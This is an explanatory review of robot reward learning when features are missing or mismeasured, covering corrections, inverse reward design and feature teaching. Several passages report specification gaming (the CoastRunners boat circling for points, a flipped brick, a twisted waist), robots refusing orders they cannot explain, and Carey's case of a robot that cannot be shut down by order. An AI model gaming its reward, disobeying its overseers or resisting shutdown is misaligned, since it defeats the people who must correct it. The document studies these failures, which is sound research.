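The main measure was *regret*, the difference in feature totals between the desired motion and the actual one. Regret was significantly lower with the new method when the fault was missing from the list (p = 0.001), but not significantly different when the fault was on it (p = 0.9991). The weights also changed less with the new method when the fault was missing (p = 0.0025), with no significant difference when it was listed (p = 0.1584).

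In a questionnaire, participants reported less unintended learning with the new method (p = 0.0046), such as less need to undo their own corrections. They did not report that the robot completed the task better (p = 0.348) or better understood what they wanted (p = 0.46).

This is fairly good evidence that the method reduces wrong learning, at least in conditions close to those it was calibrated for. The calibration and the test used the same model of arm, both involved a cup's height and angle, and the objects stayed in the same places throughout. When the feature was on the list, the new method showed no sign of performing worse than the old one (p = 0.9991), but a non-significant result from twelve participants doesn't rule that out.

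### The cup stays tilted

The questionnaire results make sense because the method stops the arm from learning the wrong thing but does not teach it to hold the cup upright. In their 2018 paper, Bobu and colleagues describe the method as a first step and say that a robot should ideally also identify the missing feature and add it to its model.

Suppose the kitchen arm passes close to someone's face and they push it away. The estimated β is low, so the weights hardly change. The arm gives way during the push, then returns to its planned path and comes just as close the next time. An engineer would be pleased that the table weight is intact, but the person would reasonably conclude that the robot is ignoring them.

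The designer must separately decide what the robot should do when its confidence (β) is low. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working on a shared task could stop and ask for clarification, while one that assists someone at close quarters could dismiss the correction and carry on. β can be low both when someone bumps into the arm by accident and when they push it to protect their face, but dismissing the push is sensible only in the first case.

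The estimate also can't distinguish a missing feature from a bad model of how people choose their pushes. Someone with limited strength on one side who wants the cup lower might push at an odd angle. The program would treat the push as unexplainable and learn less from this person than from others, even though the feature they care about is on the list.

*Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues, 2023) separates two other causes of low confidence. A robot that learned its features from examples may lack a feature, or it may have one that works only when objects are where they were during training. If the robot mistakes the second problem for the first, it will keep adding features for the same laptop, which can lead to more false associations later.

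Their test checks whether a listed feature would explain the push if the object had never moved. In a simulation, someone pushed the arm away from a laptop in a new position, and both of the robot's features were zero on its paths before and after the push. The program shifted both paths to the laptop's old position and computed the features again. The laptop feature fell from 20.13 to 18.6 while the vase feature stayed at zero, so the program moved the laptop feature to the new position. If no feature had explained the push, the robot would have asked the person to teach it a new one.

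The test assumes that each correction concerns one feature at a time, and the researchers demonstrated it only in simulation. They leave open how to tell a missing feature from a wrong model of the person.

The timing of a correction is also evidence. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang, 2026) used 876 corrections from 120 people to test the idea that a robot's behaviour looks steadily worse to a person until they intervene. Under this assumption, each moment before the correction counts as better than the next. A learner trained on these comparisons predicted well when people would intervene, and one trained on the corrected paths inferred their goal well. Combining the two worked well for both purposes, even for people whose data the learner had not seen.

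The timing of corrections might also help expose a missing feature. If people keep stepping in when none of the listed features has changed, something else must be bothering them. Wang does not use timing for this, and the learned values still depend on features chosen beforehand.

### Robots that can refuse an order

A robot with a missing feature can also misjudge whether to follow an order. In the simulation by Milli and colleagues, a person orders one of ten actions each round. The robot estimates the reward weights from all the orders so far and takes the best action under that estimate, even if the person ordered a different one. The researchers measure obedience as the probability that the robot follows an order, and advantage as the average extra reward it earns compared with a robot that always obeys.

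Some disobedience is useful when the robot has the right features. People make mistakes, and after enough orders the robot can recognise a mistake and do what the person would have preferred. Milli and colleagues prove that the ideal robot always obeys only if the person never makes a mistake. The more mistakes the person makes, the larger the robot's eventual advantage over one that always obeys, although it takes longer to reach because the orders are less informative.

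A robot that is missing features obeys less than it would with a correct list of features, and its advantage can be negative. A robot with irrelevant extra features obeys more, and its advantage still eventually reaches the maximum.

In one of their examples, three actions have the feature values (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). If the two weights add up to s, the actions score −s, 0 and s, so the middle one can never score higher than both of the others. A robot with only these features will not follow an order to take it. Suppose the person ordered the middle action because it is the only one that keeps the arm away from their face. If the robot also has a feature that is 1 for this action and 0 for the others, a large enough weight on that feature makes the action the best of the three. Each additional feature gives the robot more ways to account for an order, so it refuses fewer orders.

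Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to err on the side of too many features. This advice conflicts with the main reason for writing features by hand, which is that a short list needs less data.

Their test on the first ten orders relies on the same property. A robot that estimates the weights from a single order by maximum likelihood will follow that order whenever some set of weights makes the ordered action the best choice, so frequent refusals suggest that its list of features is incomplete. In the simulation, the test did not worsen the robot's performance when the list was complete.

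Milli and colleagues' robot obeys orders it can't explain, while the coffee-carrying arm disregards pushes it can't explain. The two approaches are compatible because obeying a correction and learning from it are separate decisions. An arm could leave the weight on its table feature unchanged and still stay where the person pushed it for the rest of the task. For someone protecting their face, that would be much better than an arm that springs back, although they would have to push it again the next day.

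### When the test fails

The test for missing features works badly when the robot's list of features is long. In the simulation, the ten actions have random feature values. Ten random points in nine or more dimensions form a shape in which every point is a corner, so for each action, some weights make it the best. A robot with nine of the ten true features would therefore pass the test every time, even if the person cared most about the tenth. Bobu and colleagues describe the same difficulty with their own method. The richer the set of possible rewards, the more likely one of them fits any single demonstration, and only a large and varied collection of demonstrations can rule them all out. Extra features thus make a robot more obedient, but they also make it harder to detect that one is still missing.

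The setting is also simpler than a kitchen because each round is independent of the last, so no order has lasting consequences. And obedience protects people only when someone can give orders, so a visitor asleep on the sofa is protected only if someone else is watching the arm.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a case in which the test fails completely. (CIRL here stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, not the driving system of the same name.) In this case, a robot's program treats a good action and a bad one as the same action, and the robot always performs the bad one. The person orders the good action every time. Because the robot cannot distinguish the two, it predicts the order perfectly, passes the test, and keeps performing the bad action indefinitely. If the good action is shutting down, the person cannot turn the robot off by ordering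 it to. Carey also shows that an error in the form of the reward, such as a single wrong sign, can remove all of a robot's incentive to accept correction.

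## What happens to the things a reward leaves out?

When a reward has no term for something, the robot has no incentive to protect or damage it. A kitchen arm whose reward has no term for the wallpaper will usually leave it alone. Harm becomes likely when protecting the omitted thing would lower the reward. For example, an arm can often work faster by leaving people less room, so a reward based only on speed encourages it to pass close to them.

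### When attributes compete

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a theorem about this kind of competition. They describe the world by L attributes and assume that a person always prefers more of each. The attributes share a limited capacity, and raising any one of them uses some of it. Each attribute k has a minimum, bₖ. The designer writes a *proxy reward* that depends on fewer than L attributes and increases with each one it includes. The robot changes the world gradually, pushing the proxy toward its highest possible value.

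If the world settles into a final state s*, then

s*ₖ = bₖ for every attribute k that the proxy leaves out

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the robot has maximized the proxy reward but left an omitted attribute above its minimum. It could then lower that attribute slightly and use the freed capacity to raise an attribute in the proxy. That would increase the proxy reward, so the reward was not at its maximum.

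For example, suppose the kitchen arm has 10 points to divide between speed, x, and room for people, y, so that x + y cannot exceed 10. The person's utility is

U = 2 − 2⁻ˣ − 2⁻ʸ

which makes each extra point of speed or room worth half as much as the one before. At y = 0 the arm brushes past people, and negative values stand for harder and harder collisions. The proxy counts only speed, and the arm starts out slow.

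| Speed, x | Room for people, y | Person's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.94 |
| 10 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 13 | −3 | −6.00 |
| 20 | −10 | −1,022 |

At first the person benefits from a faster arm. After the halfway point, each gain in speed does more harm than good, but the proxy keeps rising. How much utility is finally lost depends on the minimum value of y. If the arm is too weak to do anything worse than brush past someone, utility stops falling at 1.00. Limiting the motors' force therefore limits the damage, even though the reward has no term for people.

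A second theorem gives a condition under which the loss has no such limit. For every level of utility, the possible states that are at least that good must form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad. When this holds, the robot can push utility below any given level if the minimum of a single omitted attribute is low enough, whichever attributes the proxy includes. Diminishing returns like those in the table satisfy the condition.

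An omitted attribute can also reach its minimum without harming the person. If the person's utility were x + 0.1y, the best plan would be to put everything into speed, and optimising the incomplete proxy would produce that plan. The theorem concerns where optimisation ends up, but real training often stops much earlier, perhaps while the person is still benefiting.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The robot could hold every omitted attribute constant, so that any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a real gain. But it would need to know what those attributes are, which is the original problem. Alternatively, a person could check regularly and rewrite the proxy to include whatever matters most at that point. In the example, the person would ask for speed until x and y were both 5, and then stop. This works if the robot changes the world slowly compared with how often the person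 checks, and doesn't waste what it takes from the omitted attributes. The person must also notice what is getting worse and be able to add it to the reward, which they can't do if they can only adjust the weights on a fixed list.

### Missing features in practice

According to the original accounts, the few failures that researchers often cite as evidence that rewards leave things out had a mixture of causes. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 firsthand accounts of surprising behaviour. They separate systems that exploit a training signal from systems that break the intended limits of their environment, and acknowledge that these categories overlap. People retell such stories because they are surprising, so the stories show what can go wrong but not how often.

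The best-known case involves a missing feature. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a program trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The researchers used the game's score as the reward and assumed it would reflect finishing the race. But players score by hitting targets along the route, and the game "does not directly reward the player's progression around the course." The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire and crashed into other boats, but it scored 20% more on average than human players.

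The reward had one feature, the score. A positive weight on it favours circling, a negative weight favours avoiding targets, and a zero weight favours no behaviour over any other. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, instead blame reward shaping, treating the targets as extra encouragement on the way to the finish. That diagnosis would fit if the reward had also contained a term for finishing. Such a term was necessary but might not have been enough. On OpenAI's figures, circling would still have earned more reward unless the bonus for finishing exceeded roughly a fifth of a human player's usual score.

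OpenAI suggests that a very small amount of human feedback might have prevented the circling, but this could have worked only if the learner could represent progress around the course.

A more recent case looks much like the theorem's final state. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Bora (2026) trained a simulated humanoid robot and, for rough terrain, removed the penalty on turning its waist. The settings came from a different robot, which turns at the hips. The humanoid then walked with its waist twisted to the 45-degree limit at every step. In the logs, it earned a higher reward than the corrected version (27.4 against 25.7) and fell less often (2.8% against 5.3%), so anyone who checked only the logs would have kept the twisted version.

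Bora explains that a joint with no reward term moves to whatever position increases the rest of the reward. If twisting further always increases that reward a little, the joint twists until it reaches its mechanical limit. In the final design, the robot receives a target angle for its waist and earns reward for matching it.

### Features that measure the wrong thing

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. Their rewards included 0.125 for reaching the brick, 0.25 for grasping it and 1 for stacking it. They counted the brick as grasped when it was at least 3 centimetres above the table, because the arm would have to be holding it at that height. While they were designing these rewards, the arm learned to flip the brick over instead of grasping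 it, because they had calculated the grasping reward from "the wrong reference point on the brick."

Krakovna and colleagues say that the reward depended on the height of the brick's underside. Flipping the brick raises its underside by the brick's height without lifting the brick off the table. If the feature has the same value for a flipped brick and a slightly lifted one, no weight on that feature can favour lifting.

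The two accounts suggest different repairs. Krakovna and colleagues treat the case as a description of stacking that lacks some features. They would add that the top face must be above the underside and that the underside must line up with the other brick. Popov and colleagues describe a narrower mistake in the grasping term, which a better reference point should fix. Their account better explains what went wrong, but a designer who rewarded only the height of the underside would also need the extra conditions.

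A feature can also measure the right quantity with the wrong formula. Bora's humanoid crept forward when told to stand still. Its reward for obeying a command to stay put was

exp(−v² / 0.25)

where v is its speed in metres per second. This formula is almost flat near zero, so at 0.2 metres per second the robot still received 85% of the maximum. If creeping helps it balance even slightly, with a benefit of g for each metre per second, the best speed is about 0.125 × g / w, where w is the weight on the term. Doubling the weight halves the drift but never removes it. Bora added a penalty proportional to speed, which takes effect as soon as the robot moves, and the drift fell to between 0.01 and 0.04 metres per second.

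The same kind of fault also occurs in learned rewards. In *CriticHack* (2026), robots practised a drawer task using learned rewards that score what a camera sees. They succeeded more often but also acted on the wrong object more often. With a reward based on the true outcome, only success increased. The task, layout and training algorithm were the same, so the learned rewards caused the increase in wrong-object actions.

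### Faults that a better list would not cure

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a program to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding toward the goal and did not penalise it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) illustrate the problem with simple arithmetic. A bicycle loses 1 point for each move and earns 100 for reaching the goal. The designer adds a bonus of 3 for every move toward the goal. Moving forward and then back now earns (−1 + 3) + (−1) = 1 point, so the bicycle can collect points forever by repeating this loop without reaching the goal. The list of features is good enough, and the fault is in the size and form of the bonus. With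 a bonus of 1 instead of 3, the same loop loses a point, and reaching the goal is best again.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to add a bonus safely. The designer gives every state s a number h(s), called its *potential*, and adds this to the reward for moving from s to s′:

γ × h(s′) − h(s)

In the bicycle example, γ is 1 and the potential rises by 3 with each step toward the goal. Moving forward still earns the bonus, but moving back now loses 3 points, so the loop loses 2 points overall, as it did without shaping. Over a whole journey, the potentials of the states in between cancel out, so the total bonus depends on where the bicycle started and not on its route. Shaping therefore doesn't change which policy is best. This fix only requires measuring the distance to the goal, which the original bonus already used.

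Popov and colleagues report another failure in which the arm grasped the brick but never stacked it. Stacking would have stopped the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. The reward covers both outcomes, and which one is worth more depends on the discount factor γ. Suppose the arm earns 0.25 at every step while it holds the brick, nothing for n steps while it places it, and 1 at every step afterwards. If the task never ends, stacking is better only when γⁿ is above 0.25. With γ = 0.9, the arm should stack if the gap lasts 13 steps and keep holding if it lasts 14. With γ = 0.99, it should stack even if the gap lasts 137 steps.

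Even when stacking is the better plan, an arm that has never stacked anything has never received the larger reward. Popov and colleagues solved this by starting the arm at random points along successful attempts. It then learned the whole task within a million steps from a reward for stacking alone, whereas it learned nothing from the same reward without those starting points.

Some failures have little to do with the reward. Bora wanted the humanoid to copy a hand-written motion of lifting one leg. In the lifted pose, its centre of mass was 21 centimetres to the side of the supporting foot, so it would have toppled. Seven changes to the reward, the starting conditions and the exploration failed to make it stand on one leg. Tilting the supporting leg by about 20 degrees made the pose possible. When Bora then fed the corrected motion directly to the joints, the robot kept the lifted foot off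 the ground throughout.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

Designers write rewards with particular situations in mind, and robots later meet others. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that a robot should treat the written reward as evidence about what its designer wants, and interpret it in light of the environment it was written for. They assume that designers tend to choose a proxy that produces good behaviour there:

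P(proxy | w) ∝ exp(β × w · μ)

Here w is a candidate set of true weights, μ is the list of feature expectations that the proxy's behaviour produces in the training environment, and β is now the robot's confidence in the designer. The robot uses this formula to infer the probability of each w from the proxy. As an approximation, it can run ordinary IRL as if β people had demonstrated the proxy's behaviour in the training environment.

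In the paper's main example, an engineer called Alice writes a reward for a robot that should reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. Her training map has no lava, but the test map is 5% lava. If the list of features includes an indicator for lava, its weight doesn't affect w · μ for any route on the training map, because none of those routes touches lava. Alice's reward therefore doesn't change the robot's beliefs about that weight, even if she gave lava a weight of zero.

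This uncertainty affects the robot's behaviour only if the robot plans around it. If the robot considers lava weights of −10, 0 and +10 equally likely, the average is 0, and a robot that maximises average reward will drive straight through. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have it assume the worst plausible weights at each step. Lava then counts as −10, so any detour that loses fewer than 10 points is worthwhile. In their experiments, this robot entered lava less often than one that took Alice's reward literally.

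The method still depends on the list of features. Without the lava indicator, a lava cell scores zero for dirt, grass and target. Every candidate w then gives the cell a reward of zero, so its worst-case reward is also zero and the cautious planner has no reason to avoid it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got a robot to avoid lava without a named indicator for it, but the robot's measurements still had to register lava in some way. Each cell produced 50 numbers whose typical values depended on the terrain. When the reward was a weighted sum of these raw numbers, some of the weightings that fitted the training map also penalised lava, and the robot avoided it about as well as before. When a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target, all the methods did much worse. The robot that took the reward literally did worse because the classifier was fairly likely to label at least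 one lava cell as a target. The cautious robot did worse because the behaviour it reasoned from was planned on the labels. It had to find weights on the raw numbers that matched this behaviour and also estimate how uncertain those weights were, which is harder when the labels are not a weighted sum of the numbers. Raw measurements can therefore substitute for a feature that nobody thought to name, provided that the designer keeps them and some weighting of them comes close to the true reward. The researchers doubt that this would hold if the robot recorded terrain only as red, green and blue values.

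A cautious robot avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. It would drive around an unfamiliar pot of gold, and a kitchen arm might refuse to reach past a new toaster. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that robots will need to ask their designers about such cases. The method also relies on the proxy working well in the training environment. If the reward scores a crash above staying parked, as several published driving rewards do, the robot will treat bad behaviour as evidence of what its designer wanted.

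### Designing for one environment at a time

Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) used the same idea to make rewards easier to write in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*. Designers usually look for one set of weights that works in every training environment, but fixing the behaviour in one often spoils it in another. Ratner and colleagues let people choose separate weights for each environment. Their program treats each choice as evidence about a single true reward and multiplies the probabilities.

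They tested this in two studies, with 30 people setting weights for a simulated grid and 60 setting them for a simulated robot arm. The arm's reward had four features: its distances from a person's head, the person's torso, a vase and a table. Across both studies, separate design took 51.4% less time on average. It also led to 69.8% less regret, the true reward lost in new environments compared with the best possible behaviour.

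Follow-up studies on the grid varied the difficulty of the task, the number of environments and how many features each one contained. On average, designing separately took 25.7% less time and led to 43.6% less regret, a smaller advantage than before. The advantage was largest when each environment contained three or four of the five features. With only two, the trade-offs were easy either way, and with all five, people had to consider every feature at once even when they designed separately. Designing separately clearly saved time with five environments but not with three, seven or nine, although regret was lower in every case.

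These results concern only the weights. Participants moved sliders for features that the researchers had chosen, and they saw the desired path before they started. If the arm's feature list had left out the person's head, participants could not have added it with the sliders in any environment.

Separate design might still help expose such a gap. Suppose distance to the person is missing, and the designer uses the laptop slider to keep the arm away from them. In one kitchen the laptop sits beside the person, so the designer turns the slider up. In another, avoiding the laptop would push the arm into the person, so the designer turns it down. The program would treat the disagreement as imprecision and compute a compromise. Different settings are normal, because many weights can produce the same path in one kitchen. But if no single setting works in both, the list of features is too short for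 the task. This problem could not arise in Ratner and colleagues' experiments, because every desired path came from a reward that the sliders could express.

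## Can people teach a robot the features it lacks?

A push or a slider can change how much a listed feature counts, but adding a feature takes information that isn't in the list. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) let people supply that information through *feature traces*, in which a person moves the robot's arm from a place where the missing quantity is high to a place where it is low. When someone pushes the arm, its program estimates β, as in the coffee-carrying experiments. If the estimate is 0.1 or more, the program adjusts the weights as usual. If it is lower, the arm stops and the robot asks for feature traces.

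To teach a robot arm the feature "closeness to a laptop", a person holds the arm's hand over the middle of the laptop and leads it away until they are comfortable with the distance. They do this several times, in different directions and from different heights. The points where they stop determine the size of the protected zone, so the person sets its radius instead of the designer.

### How a movement becomes a feature

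A small neural network computes the new feature, φ(s), from raw measurements such as the positions of the arm's joints and nearby objects. The program trains the network on pairs of moments, using the Bradley–Terry model to compare them:

P(s ranks above s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′)))

Within a trace, every earlier moment should rank above every later one. A trace of 40 moments gives 780 pairs, and ten such traces give 7,800. These pairs only set the order within each trace, so the network could still give one whole trace much higher values than another. To prevent this, the program also pairs the starts of different traces, does the same with the ends, and trains the network to treat each of these pairs as a tie. Ten traces add 90 ties. If a trace can't run all the way from the highest value to the lowest, the person can rate its start and end from 0 to 10.

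The program adds the network trained on the traces to the reward basis with a weight of zero, then uses the push that started the process to update that weight. Suppose the push lowered the total for closeness to the laptop from 12 to 7. If weights are treated as penalties and α = 0.2, the ordinary update gives 0 − 0.2 × (7 − 12) = 1, so the arm is now penalized for being close to the laptop.

Traces can reveal a missing feature because the network learns from raw measurements, so it can give different values to two moments that have the same features in Φ.

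### Traces compared with demonstrations

Bobu and colleagues taught a real seven-jointed arm six features. One was closeness to a person, the feature the coffee-carrying arm had lacked. Its protected zone reached further in front of the person than to the side. The researchers compared each learned feature with the intended one at 10,000 arm positions, many of them far from any trace. The errors were much smaller than those of untrained networks (p < 0.0001) and generally shrank as the researchers added traces. Four traces were enough for the table and laptop features. The network learned only the general shape of the hardest feature, which penalised passing over either of two objects or, more mildly, between them.

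A designer could instead drop the list of features and learn the whole reward from raw measurements and demonstrations. The researchers compared their method with a version of maximum entropy IRL that does this with a neural network. In each of three tests, the arm lacked one relevant feature, which involved the laptop, the table or the person. The IRL method also received the features the arm already had, and its demonstrations contained more recorded moments on average than the traces (61 against 39). Traces still produced a reward closer to the true one at every amount of data tested (p < 0.0001) and paths that scored better (p = 0.0001).

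A good demonstration avoids the space above the laptop, so it gives little information about how bad that space is, whereas a trace starts there. Demonstrations also have to convey both what matters and how much it matters. This is less of a problem when only one simple thing matters. When the true reward depended only on distance to the table, learning from demonstrations eventually worked well too.

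Twelve people who were new to the method then taught the table, laptop and person features, giving ten traces for each. Because of the pandemic, they dragged a simulated arm with a cursor. Their features were much better than untrained ones (p < 0.0001) and not significantly worse than the researchers' own (p = 0.0964), though a study this small could easily miss a real difference. When a participant taught the arm its one missing feature and the researchers supplied the pushes that set the weights, the resulting reward was still closer to the true one than a reward learned from expert demonstrations on the real arm (p < 0.0001).

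The advantage disappeared when the researchers built a whole reward from features participants had taught. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), a longer paper by the same team, concludes that a noisy or incorrect feature can make reward learning worse. It suggests showing people the learned feature, or behaviour that results from it, and letting them decide whether to keep the feature.

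Participants, who all had technical backgrounds, also had more help than they would get at home. They watched an instruction video and practised on another feature, and then the researchers told them what to teach. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether people can teach a feature they know only implicitly, which is the usual situation when someone pushes a robot away.

### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

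A trace can be as ambiguous as a push. If a cup stands beside the laptop, a person who leads the arm away from one also leads it away from the other. In October 2026, Ngui, McBeth and Amato proposed a remedy in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*. The robot replays the same motion while a person rearranges the nearby objects until the motion becomes acceptable.

Suppose the arm passes 5 centimetres from both the laptop and the cup. Pushing the arm 20 centimetres away from them increases both distances to about 25. Sliding the laptop 20 centimetres away instead increases its distance to 25 and leaves the cup's at 5. The arm's speed, posture and path length don't change either, so only the laptop's distance can explain the edit.

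The researchers tested scene edits with the original trace-learning network and two new designs. Their relational model scores each object separately, using its position relative to the robot's hand. Moving an object to the left therefore has the same effect as moving the hand to the right. Their graph models work out how objects relate to one another, so they can represent situations such as an open cup next to a laptop.

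| What the arm should avoid | What the teacher moved | Original network | Relational model | Graph models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | Arm | Learned it | Learned it | Learned it, one of them with more traces |
| Laptop | Laptop | Found only small areas above it | Learned it | Protected too wide an area |
| Laptop, but not the cup beside it | Arm | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Laptop, but not the cup beside it | Laptop | Failed | Came close to the intended feature | Protected too wide an area |

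The third and fourth rows are the best evidence that editing the scene helps. When the teacher moved the arm, every model learned to avoid the area around both objects. Moving the laptop instead let a model distinguish the two objects, but only if its inputs suited that kind of teaching.

In another test, the arm had to avoid the laptop only while carrying an open cup. The researchers gave ordinary traces with an open cup. With a closed cup, they gave "no preference" traces, along which the feature should stay constant. The original network had no input for whether the cup was open, so it learned the same feature for both cups. The graph models had almost no error with the closed cup. The teacher moved only the arm in this test, not the scene, so the graph models' advantage came from their extra inputs.

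This evidence is early. Ngui and colleagues generated the traces themselves and left both a user study and learning weights from edits to future work. They also specified by hand each object's type and whether it was open, fragile or hot. A family could teach such an arm to avoid fragile vases, but not to take special care with one that belonged to a grandmother, because it would be described the same way as any other fragile vase.

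An earlier method, *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (2023), has a program do the editing. After the robot fails, a person demonstrates what it should have done. The program then searches for the smallest change to a visual concept, such as an object's colour or shape, that would make the robot act similarly to the demonstration. This is less work for the person, but the program can change only the concepts it already represents. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* instead lets people describe a missing feature in words, and a language model writes the code for it.

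### Absent or under-taught?

A robot arm may pass too close to someone because it has no feature for distance to people. It may also have the feature but give it the wrong weight, because people's feedback contained little information about it. Such a feature is *under-taught*. Feature traces, scene edits and spoken corrections can add an absent feature. Several other methods from 2026 address under-taught features by changing only the weights on an existing list of features.

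In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (May 2026), Merker and colleagues treat wide variation in a feature across demonstrations as a sign that people haven't taught it well enough. But some features naturally vary more than others, so their program first simulates demonstrators who care about different combinations of features, and records how much each feature varies when they care about it and when they don't. It then compares the real demonstrations with these records to find the most likely set of neglected features.

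Wide variation in a feature can also mean that the person doesn't care about it, so the robot names the feature and asks for new demonstrations that take it into account. When the program fits the weights, it gives the named feature a high β in the new demonstrations and a low β in the original ones. It does the opposite for the other features.

Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm. The researchers measured how much the learned reward's performance changed, with 1 being the full range from the worst available motion to the best. Performance rose by 0.021 when the robot named the under-taught feature. It fell by 0.018 when the robot only asked for more demonstrations, and by 0.016 when people first watched the robot's current best attempt. Naming the feature was significantly better than either alternative (p < 0.001), but the gain was small.

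The gain also depended on the weighting. When the program treated all demonstrations alike, performance fell by 0.017 even after the robot had named the feature. When it applied the special weighting in all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant (p ≥ 0.183). Much of the benefit may therefore come from the program having information about what people were attending to, and less from better demonstrations. Naming the feature did make the other features vary more in people's new demonstrations.

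Asking for more demonstrations puts the work back on someone who has already struggled to show the feature. *Asking Smarter Questions*, published by the same researchers in October 2026, replaces the new demonstrations with comparisons. The program keeps what it learned from the original demonstrations about well-taught features, discards what it seemed to learn about under-taught ones, and starts the weights of apparently irrelevant features near zero. It then picks the pair of motions whose comparison should reduce its uncertainty the most, usually a pair that differs in the under-taught features. A language model labels features as irrelevant based on what "a typical human" would consider necessary, so a feature that matters to someone with unusual preferences may start with a weight near zero.

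In simulation, this starting point improved performance over the standard method by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%. In a study with 12 people, the new starting point and telling people which feature to focus on each led to a better reward (p < 0.001). Each helped more when combined with the other (p = 0.002). People rated the physical demand of answering questions at 3.8 out of 100, while a different group had rated that of giving demonstrations at 31.7.

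The researchers also had a real robot arm carry a knife past a cat. The simulated demonstrations given beforehand had ignored the cat. After ten questions with simulated answers, the standard method still moved the knife much closer to the cat than the new method did.

In simulations with a single under-taught feature, however, telling people to focus on it helped only at first, and performance later declined. Answers about one feature alone don't show how to balance it against the others. One participant was likewise not "sure how much to prioritize" the named feature.

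A robot can also learn too little about a feature because its surroundings offer no choice that depends on it, as in the kitchen where every route passes equally close to the laptop. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses a program to generate more informative surroundings. For a delivery robot, it might change a stretch of grass to gravel. For each scene, the program plans the best routes under different candidate weights, then shows people the two routes whose comparison would be most informative. But it still learns only the weights for a fixed list of features.

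### When the diagnosis is wrong

In both of Merker and colleagues' user studies, the robot always had the correct diagnosis. If a feature is missing from the list, their method could lead the robot to ask about the wrong thing. Suppose distance to people is not on the list, and a demonstrator steers around someone who sits in a different place each time. The distance to the laptop then varies widely, so the robot asks about the laptop. The robot may learn from the answers how much the laptop matters, but it still has no feature for distance to the person.

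The opposite mistake is possible with feature traces. After a clumsy push, the robot might ask to be taught something it can already measure.

A robot can also have a feature that measures the wrong thing. In the knife experiment, the stove feature was the distance from the robot's hand to the centre of the cooktop. A stove is large, so the hand could pass close to its edge and still score as fairly far away. *Asking Smarter Questions* acknowledges that this is only a loose measure of closeness. More questions about how much the stove matters would not make the feature measure distance from the edge. Feature traces might do better, because a person could start them above different parts of the stove.

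### What people have to notice and show

Every method that adds a feature relies on someone noticing that it is missing. Merker and colleagues' study suggests that this can be difficult. People who watched the robot's best attempt often misidentified the feature that needed attention, even though the researchers had told them all four things that mattered. A person at home has no such list. Someone giving spoken corrections also has to watch the robot and work out what is wrong.

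To teach a robot a missing feature, people must be able to demonstrate it, and a feature trace starts in the situation the robot should avoid. To teach a robot arm to keep a cup upright, a person first turns the cup upside down. To teach it to stay away from someone's face, they first bring it close to the face. Ngui and colleagues avoid this danger by having people move a virtual robot in extended reality, where they can also make changes such as swapping an empty cup for a full one.

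Some concerns are hard to show. Bobu and colleagues doubt that people would know how to trace something as abstract as comfort, and expect strict limits to be cumbersome to teach. *SIRL* (2023) instead learns features by asking people which behaviours seem similar to them. The paper describes the results as "far from perfect", but the learned features carried over to new situations better than features learned without such questions.

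### The designer still chooses the inputs

A person can only teach a feature that the network can compute from its inputs. In the trace experiments, the inputs included the positions of the arm's joints and of two objects. A person couldn't have taught the arm to avoid a third object that moved around, because that object's position wasn't an input, or to slow down near the laptop, because speed can't be computed from a single set of positions.

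Adding more inputs can make a feature harder to learn. The fullest description of the arm and objects had 97 numbers, and *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* reports that networks often learned coincidental patterns in them. The researchers cut the list to 36 numbers, 27 for positions and 9 for the hand's orientation. That was still too many for some features, so in the main experiments they trained each network on either positions or orientation. An automatic test chose the right group about 85% of the time.

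With all 36 numbers and no such choice, quality dropped significantly for two features, closeness to a person and closeness to a laptop that had moved since training. When the researchers kept only the nine inputs that mattered for the difficult two-object feature, the network learned that feature's finer details. The designer therefore faces the same trade-off as with a list of features, since fewer inputs make teaching faster but restrict what people can teach.

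*Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (2024) makes a similar criticism of earlier teaching methods, which used either hand-written features or simple measurements such as positions. Its method uses people's preferences to adjust how a robot represents camera images. This widens what people could teach, but only to what a camera can see.

### People who are not there to object

*Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) argues that a robot's representation of a task should reflect what humans care about, because humans ultimately judge how well it performs. In practice, the people who teach the robot are those who are present while it moves and can intervene.

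Suppose a robot arm in a kitchen leaves a hot pan near the edge of the counter, and a child reaches for it an hour later. Nobody pushed the arm to correct it at the time, because nothing seemed wrong. A parent who works out what happened could still teach the arm to keep pans away from the edge, provided its inputs include the positions of the pan and the edge. But if the arm runs noisily at night and only the neighbours downstairs can hear it, its owner may never learn that there is anything to correct.

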